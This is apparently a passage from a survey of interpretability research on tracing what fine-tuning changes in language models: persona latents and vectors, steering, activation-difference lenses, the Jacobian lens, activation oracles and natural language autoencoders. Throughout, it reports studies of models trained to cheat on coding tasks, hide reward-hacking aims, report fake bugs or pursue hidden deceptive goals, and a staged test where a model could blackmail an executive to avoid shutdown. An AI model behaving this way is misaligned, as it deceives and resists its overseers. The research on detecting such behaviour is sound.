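In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The latent's activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the latent was more active and the model had become more deceptive in other tests.

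This makes the latent promising as an early warning, though the test was fairly easy. The researchers had chosen the latent for its connection to misalignment in the same kinds of model, and the aligned models had mostly been trained on correct answers in the same domains. A harder test would include harmless models that might also activate the latent, such as one fine-tuned to write dialogue for villains.

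Repair took little training. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step (140 in total, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another), the insecure-code model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health data had mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

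Such a fast recovery could mean that benign training suppresses the persona but leaves it easy to reactivate, as with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models. Repeating their reverse fine-tuning test here, with a small amount of bad advice as the training data, could settle the question.

Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for, could measure it easily, and were comparing models separated by only brief fine-tuning. They also ranked the latents using the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them without knowing about the misalignment. The researchers did not show how to test which of the 100 matter when the behaviour is unknown.

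### Persona vectors

If the trait is known in advance, a researcher can build a direction for it without a learned dictionary. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are built automatically from a written description of a trait such as "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their method turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The researcher runs the model with each kind of instruction and averages its activations over each group of responses. The persona vector is the average for the encouraging instructions minus the average for the discouraging ones (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

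To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait, a researcher can run both versions on the same prompts, average their activations, and project the difference onto v:

shift = (h̄_tuned − h̄_base) · v / ‖v‖

For example, if v is (3, 4) and fine-tuning moves the average activation by (1, 2), the shift along v is (3 + 8) / 5 = 2.2. The correspondence problem applies here too, since v has to represent the same thing in both models.

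The same projection can screen data before any fine-tuning. The starting model processes each training response, and the researcher measures how far its activations point along v. According to Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between these projections and later changes in behaviour. A researcher could then inspect or remove the examples with high projections. But this method only detects traits that someone thought to describe, and a correlation across datasets doesn't show that removing a particular example would prevent the change.

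Predicting how much a trait will grow is harder than detecting a risk. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested another method for predicting behaviour before training. On one task with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The warning was still useful, because keyword and semantic searches of the data had predicted no risk.

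### Steering during fine-tuning

Researchers can also use a persona vector to prevent a trait. They could subtract it whenever the fine-tuned model answers, but Chen and colleagues proposed adding it during training and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. The added vector is meant to supply the shift towards the trait that the weights would otherwise learn.

Suppose the training data favour a trait strength of 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 3. If the researcher adds 3 along v throughout training, training doesn't push the weights to supply any, and the model returns to about 0 when the vector is removed. If the researcher adds only 2, the weights learn the remaining 1. Real training is less exact, because the vector may also substitute for things the model was supposed to learn.

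Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured this cost. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then used just enough steering to return hallucination to its original level:

| Method | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| No steering | 93% |
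| Steering during training | 79% |
| Steering when the model answers | 37% |

Steering during training preserved much more of what the model had learned, though it still lowered the model's score on the new facts by 14 percentage points. It did not change the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In separate experiments on clean medical data, it had a negligible effect on MMLU.

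General knowledge is only one thing that steering could damage. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination and measured how often each complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | With strongest steering | Hallucination score with strongest steering |
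|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination, and MMLU scores did not reflect this. In this case, refusal mostly improved, perhaps because the hallucination data had badly weakened it and steering prevented some of that damage. Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, success on HarmBench ended at its starting level, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%.

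Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. This difference may partly explain why hallucination remained so high. The training data also differed, and each setting in the later study had only one run. Even so, the results are a good reason to test refusals as well as knowledge before relying on this kind of steering.

### Reading fine-tuning from unrelated text

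Persona vectors require a named trait, and Wang and colleagues used questions that exposed the misalignment. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that even a few words of unrelated text can be enough to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and calculated, for each of the first five token positions j,

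δ̄_j = average of (h_j^tuned − h_j^base)

in the middle layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a passage and leaves whatever fine-tuning added everywhere. The researchers then read δ̄_j with the logit lens or by inserting it into another prompt with Patchscopes. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

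They tested the method on 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given an unusual behaviour or belief. These included models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents, models with emergent misalignment, and models that played a word-guessing game. Another model had learned to prefer cats from number sequences that never mentioned them, and its top tokens from Patchscopes included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Steering a model trained on risky financial advice made it recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

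To check that they weren't just seeing what they expected, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5. It had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another model graded its description from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
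| Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Model outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 often requires only the rough topic, so 91% doesn't mean the agent usually identified what the model had learned. The gap at grade 4 is more impressive because it concerns details. Outputs can also fail to reveal a trait at all. In one test from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a model had learned to assume its user was a woman, and neither of two methods that compare outputs detected this assumption.

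The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original base model. The trace was therefore still detectable when the difference also included the much larger change from all of the chat training.

### Are the test models too easy?

The trace probably exists because the training data are so uniform. If every document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely, whatever the text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the base model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting.

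Mixing in ordinary web text weakened the trace considerably, even with only one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no longer above 2. But some models also learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text sharply reduced both the trace and the model's belief in the facts. A weaker trace can therefore mean that the model is more realistic or that it has learned less.

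Minder and colleagues found that emergent misalignment persisted when they added unrelated conversations to the training data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where chat data made up half of the training data, only one of six models showed clear misalignment, at 18%. The base models differed, so how much dilution weakens this trait may depend on the model.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the three pairs of models that Minder and colleagues examined. This is their best evidence that the effect is specific to narrow fine-tuning. However, they didn't have the companies' training data, and chat training has no single subject that a list of tokens could reveal. Chat training could produce a large and consistent change in activations that is hard to interpret with this method. Adapting models to food, medical or satellite images, which is somewhat broader training, left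 weak traces that sometimes still helped the agent.

The objection also applies to other diffing tools. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports recovering latents responsible for fine-tuned behaviours and raising no false alarm on two identical copies of Llama, but it used the same four kinds of test model. Success on these models shows that a tool can find a narrow change, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool can find a trait learned from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

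In 2026, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods to teach three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. To control for how strongly each model had learned its quirk, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference model. The most realistic method altered part of the preference data from OLMo 2's original post-training and then repeated that whole stage.

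The researchers tried to read the quirks with steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations. The tools' success varied greatly between models that behaved alike. Quirks from the realistic method were often harder to read than those added afterwards, and quirks that a model had learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still. No other ranking of the training methods was consistent across quirks, tools and base models. A tool's success rate on one set of test models is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on another, though these results come from very small models.

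Researchers disagree about how to improve the test models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without stopping the model from learning the trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns against adding chat data arbitrarily, and recommends preference training, then moving the weights partway back towards the original model. It also notes that two models can show a trait equally often while one has lost much of its fluency.

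A weak trace may still be detectable with other tools. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' logits instead of their activations, found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Dilution had therefore made the change harder to find with the Activation Difference Lens but had not completely hidden it.

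### A trait nobody planted

Xiao and Aranguri avoided artificial test models by looking for unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public post-training data. They compared the checkpoint before preference training, M₀, with the one after it, M₁. For a prompt that the two answered differently, they computed

v_behaviour = ā(answer from M₁) − ā(answer from M₀)

where ā is the average activation over an answer. They did the same for each training example, subtracting the average for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one. The cosine between the two vectors measures how closely the example pushes in the direction of the change. M₀ processes all the answers, so the correspondence problem doesn't arise.

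Grouping the similarities revealed several changes that nobody had specified in advance. After preference training, the model put more titles in bold and gave longer replies to greetings. It also sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, although it refused the same requests without one. The corresponding training examples included pairs in which a harmful answer was labeled as better than a refusal. An automated process had created the pairs by sampling answers from 20 models and using GPT-4o to choose the best, and it evidently produced some bad ones.

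To test whether the data caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 examples and retrained from the earlier checkpoint with the top 30,000 altered. Removing those examples cut the harmful response rate by about 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Forked runs like these provide much stronger evidence about the cause than a similarity score does. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for one that used a language model as judge.

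The study tested only one behaviour this way, because each test required a full repeat of preference training. It shows that researchers can use activation differences to trace an unwanted change to ordinary, varied training data when they have both checkpoints and the dataset. Whether the Activation Difference Lens could have found the behaviour from unrelated text remains unproven, but both checkpoints are public, so other researchers could test this.

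## The Jacobian lens, 2026

Minder and colleagues read some of their activation differences with the logit lens, which is less reliable in layers further from the output. The tuned lens predicts the output better from those layers, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can show an answer before the model has computed it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third lens, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is built from the effects that activations have on later output. They used it to look for unspoken reasoning steps in Claude models and to compare models before and after training.

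### Averaging a table of sensitivities

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁ · x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the outputs are 2 and 5. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to both. Raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to y₁ and 0.3 to y₂. Dividing these changes by 0.1 gives the Jacobian at this point:

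| | Change per unit of x₁ | Change per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 2 |
| y₂ | 1 | 3 |

The top row depends on the starting point, because y₁ is the product of the two inputs. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the top row is 3 and 4. The average of the two tables has 2 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row.

In a transformer, the inputs are the entries of the residual stream at layer ℓ, the outputs are the entries of the final residual stream, and each prompt gives a different table. A table from one prompt mixes the model's general use of a direction with its use on that prompt. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues compute

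J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The later positions matter because a model may work something out at one word and use it several words later. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers left out the last layer, which sometimes added noise.) The lens then decodes an activation in the usual way:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

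Suppose h is (1, 2) and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". Without normalisation, the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "Rome" a score of 2. The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by the average Jacobian, which gives (8, 7), so it ranks "Paris" higher.

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to a whole activation, as if the later layers were linear. Hewitt's objection to treating the residual stream as linear therefore also applies to the lens, and a readout is only a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

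### How it differs from the older lenses

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens shows which final prediction usually goes with an activation, while the Jacobian lens shows which words would become more likely, at the current position or later, if the activation were scaled up slightly.

One test prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it produced only fragments of words.

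Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. In most layers, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the tuned lens is still better for finding when a model's output becomes predictable. But in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.

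Neel Nanda explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. If an activation represents basketball, a fitted map also learns what later layers usually compute from that concept. A very small change to the activation doesn't trigger that further computation, so the Jacobian stays closer to what the activation currently represents. Nanda also notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the original paper's tests, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later positions.

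The method takes little enough compute to repeat on many checkpoints. It requires no training, and averaging over ten prompts was already enough for it to outperform both older lenses at finding intermediate steps.

### Swapping unspoken steps

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that can be built from a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

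The researchers tested whether the model uses the concepts the lens detects by swapping one concept for another. They measured an activation's coordinates along two token directions, exchanged them, and left the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. On 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap made the intended new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

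Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Arithmetic gave similar evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching with average activations, which doesn't use the lens, changed the answer at about the same depths.

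The researchers then built concept vectors without the lens, from average activations, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. They tried both parts on two-step questions and on a simpler task in which the model chose an item, such as a sport, and named it:

| What they swapped | Named item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
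| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. Its influence on naming is partly expected because the lens selects directions that make words more likely. The two-step results are more informative because the swapped word is not the answer.

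A single swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of replacing France with China, which changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked best for countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps of number words failed in all 48, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the directions for number words don't match how the model represents those numbers. Across all four categories, the success rate was 40%, rising to 53% when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

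### What the model can do without it

In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid blocking its answer directly. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

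Information can also influence the output without going through the J-space. In a set of eight passages, swapping the name of the passage's language, for example from Spanish to French, changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width, but no character count appeared in the lens until a question required one.

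If further training makes a task more automatic, a word could disappear from the lens between checkpoints even though the model still uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same concern about monitoring, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

Removing selected words can also test what good behaviour depends on. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. With these and related words removed, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Recognising the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, but the model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 93% of runs.

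### Layers 38 to 92

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives useful readings from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before that, its top words are mostly noise, and afterwards they are mostly the next token. Within the useful range, the same word often stays near the top across neighbouring positions, which suggests that the word represents something about the context and not just the current token.

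The lower boundary could be a property of the lens, because an average linear map may be too crude for layers so far from the output. But an experiment that doesn't use the lens suggests that something also changes in the model there. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This result doesn't rule out content in earlier layers that the lens misses.

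The paper compares the J-space with the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain places it in a shared channel that many specialised systems can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the result a landmark, but note that the model lacks the brain's recurrent loops and dedicated workspace cells. In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues consider the case for a workspace inconclusive, partly because the paper doesn't identify the separate modules that a workspace would connect. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in some shared space, but takes no strong position on the analogy. The paper's swapping and training results don't depend on the analogy.

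### Before and after post-training

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a base model and the post-trained production model that Anthropic made from it. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was changed to a standard 1,000 mg, it included "safe" and "safely". The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

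The same difference appeared in three small sets of prompts, in which users mentioned a bereavement, described a hazard, or asked the model to choose something without naming it yet. Both models had the relevant words near the top of the readout while writing their answers, but in the post-trained model the words usually appeared there earlier, while it was processing the user's message.

The researchers suggest that this happens because, after post-training, the model no longer needs to predict what a user would write next, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its answer. If so, post-training changes when the model computes its reaction, which comparing the answers alone would not reveal.

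They also found signs that post-training makes the model represent conflicts with its own behaviour. In one experiment, they wrote the start of the model's answer, choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared much more strongly in the post-trained model's readout than in the base model's. The post-trained model still went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases.

In another experiment, both models had to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named concept. The concept usually appeared anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's, and "damn" in 82% compared with 30%. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure, but acknowledge that the words may be a response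 to the instruction itself.

These comparisons read out the models' internal states without changing them, so they show what differs between the models but not whether the difference affects their answers. Researchers could test this by removing the danger words only from the user's message and checking whether the model still warns about the overdose. As with the tuned lens, reporting results from both a shared map and a separate map for each model would help distinguish a new reaction from a change of coordinates.

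The readouts suggest that pretraining alone produces a J-space and that post-training changes what appears in it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space emerges during pretraining or whether it emerges suddenly. Computing the lens at successive Pythia checkpoints could answer both questions for small models, if they have a J-space.

### Four stages of a misaligned model

The most detailed comparison of training stages used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared an ordinary baseline with three later checkpoints. The first came after training on synthetic documents about cheating, the second after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the third after safety training. They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts, started its answer with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly"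 in the readout.

The words were almost absent from the baseline. They were already common after training on the synthetic documents, increased with reinforcement learning, and decreased only partly with safety training. This fits the model's behaviour, since safety training had made it behave well in chat but had not stopped it from misbehaving on programming tasks.

These words might also appear early because the model was trained on documents about cheating, even if it has no intention to cheat. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its subject that appear even when the model processes unrelated text. The lens showed no signal on non-coding prompts, so any such trace doesn't appear on all prompts. A better test would be to train a control model on documents that describe the same cheating but don't lead the model to cheat.

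In a second model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models while hiding this aim, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. It showed neither word in the baseline, and the logit lens did not show either in the trained model. Szablewski and colleagues' tests on small models suggest caution about how far such successes carry over to other models.

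### Training on answers the model never has to give

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect might also change how it acts when it isn't asked to. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, let the model work on each one, and cut each transcript off at a random turn. By then the model had sometimes already done something wrong, and sometimes only had the chance to. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

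To produce the target answers, the researchers gave the original model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. The model wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs, applying the relevant principles to the task. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reflection. They computed the loss only on the reflection, so the training never directly rewarded or penalised the model's actions in the task.

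Neither test contained reflection questions. In one, the model had to write a progress report after being given one of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and created a fake one. The other had 100 scenarios in which the system prompt told the model to pursue a hidden, deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. A language model graded five answers per case, from 0 for openly disclosing the deception to 1 for fully carrying it out.

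After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space while the model processed the test prompts. To find out whether they mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words on the first test and 63 on the second. They did this in both the original and the trained model:

| Test | Model | Dishonesty score | With ethics words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
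| Fake bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fake bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fake-bug test, removing the words reversed most of the improvement but left the original model's score unchanged, so general damage from the ablation probably doesn't explain the reversal. On the hidden-aim test, removing them made the original model more deceptive too. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit of training on that test came through something other than these words.

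This is stronger evidence than a readout, because the researchers changed the training and then intervened on the internal change it produced. But the reflections may not have needed to be tied to particular tasks. Thousands of paragraphs about honesty could have made the model more honest in general, much as narrow training on bad advice can make a model broadly malicious, and that would also put words such as "honest" in the J-space. Training a second model on the same reflections attached to the wrong transcripts would help separate these explanations. Another useful control would be to remove an equal number of unrelated words from the trained model.

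Even if the general explanation is right, the method could still be useful, because it improved behaviour without examples of that behaviour. Researchers do not yet know how far the improvement extends beyond these two tests, or whether it lasts through further training.

### Reproductions and limits

Nanda reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which differs from the Claude results. The evidence that the two are separate may therefore not hold for every prompt or model. Anthropic has released code and worked with Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, on a demonstration with open models, so other groups can check this.

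Because J_ℓ is an average, a direction that matters only in unusual contexts may have little influence on it, and this could hide exactly the kind of change that narrow fine-tuning produces. Even a good readout is an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without showing how the model relates them.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can show "phot" but not "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear and compared them with the averages for other words. On two-step questions, this lens worked about equally well for intermediate words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer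 too early, and its vocabulary has to be chosen in advance. Another version trains a language model to propose short phrases. On the blackmail prompt, it produced "expose his affair and", where the Jacobian lens had shown only "black".

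## Descriptions of activations in sentences and their use in audits, 2025–2026

Several groups have used a second language model, called the verbaliser, to describe activations in prose, because sentences can express how concepts are related, unlike the list of tokens a lens produces. By 2026, Anthropic was using such descriptions to audit Claude models before release. One of these descriptions led the auditors to a fault in the training data.

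### From a patched prompt to an oracle

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbaliser is the model under study. A researcher saves the vector at one token, such as "France", then runs a second prompt, such as "The currency of X is", with the saved vector in place of the one at X, and treats the continuation as a description of the vector. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, note that the usual test inserts the vector at every layer in turn and counts an answer as correct if any of the outputs contains it, which allows 32 attempts in a 32-layer model.

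LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues (2024), trains the verbaliser to answer questions. Its dataset pairs activations from conversations with questions whose answers follow from an instruction given there. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and the question is how the assistant engages the user.

In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen and colleagues added more training tasks and called the resulting model an activation oracle. Some tasks are binary classifications. In others, the oracle receives activations from ordinary text and is trained to predict the tokens before or after them. Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

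These oracles are trained on the original model's activations and then applied to those of its fine-tuned versions without further training. This is convenient for comparing the models, but it assumes that fine-tuning has left most activation directions unchanged. Training the oracle on the fine-tuned model may not be a safe alternative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compared oracles that differed only in whether their training activations came from Qwen3-8B or from versions fine-tuned on the word-guessing game Taboo, and reported blind spots for specific concepts.

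Answers can also depend on how the researcher words the question. To reduce this problem, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", repeats the question with the two words swapped, and averages the results. If "evaluation" leads by 1.5 logits in one order and trails by 0.5 in the other, its average lead is 0.5 logits.

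### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training examples with known answers, and it answers only what someone thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided both restrictions. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. Each training step works as follows:

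1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads z, without access to h, and produces an estimate ĥ. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned affine map.
3. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

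The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation where it expects a word. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs), so training an NLA takes far more compute than training an oracle. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts finished NLAs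 for open models, so other researchers can avoid most of this computation.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The reward depends on the reconstructed vector, so a description can score well without being true. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions did become garbled while FVE rose. To look for a subtler code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

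False details are a more common problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. An incorrect name from the same dynasty can still move the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training while the FVE rose, which is direct evidence that better reconstruction doesn't make the descriptions more truthful.

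A description can also omit something important. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the unspoken reasoning steps found with the Jacobian lens were in a component that never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These rules are useful, but the researchers could test them only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Reading the text can't confirm a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

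Interventions can help test whether a description is accurate. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

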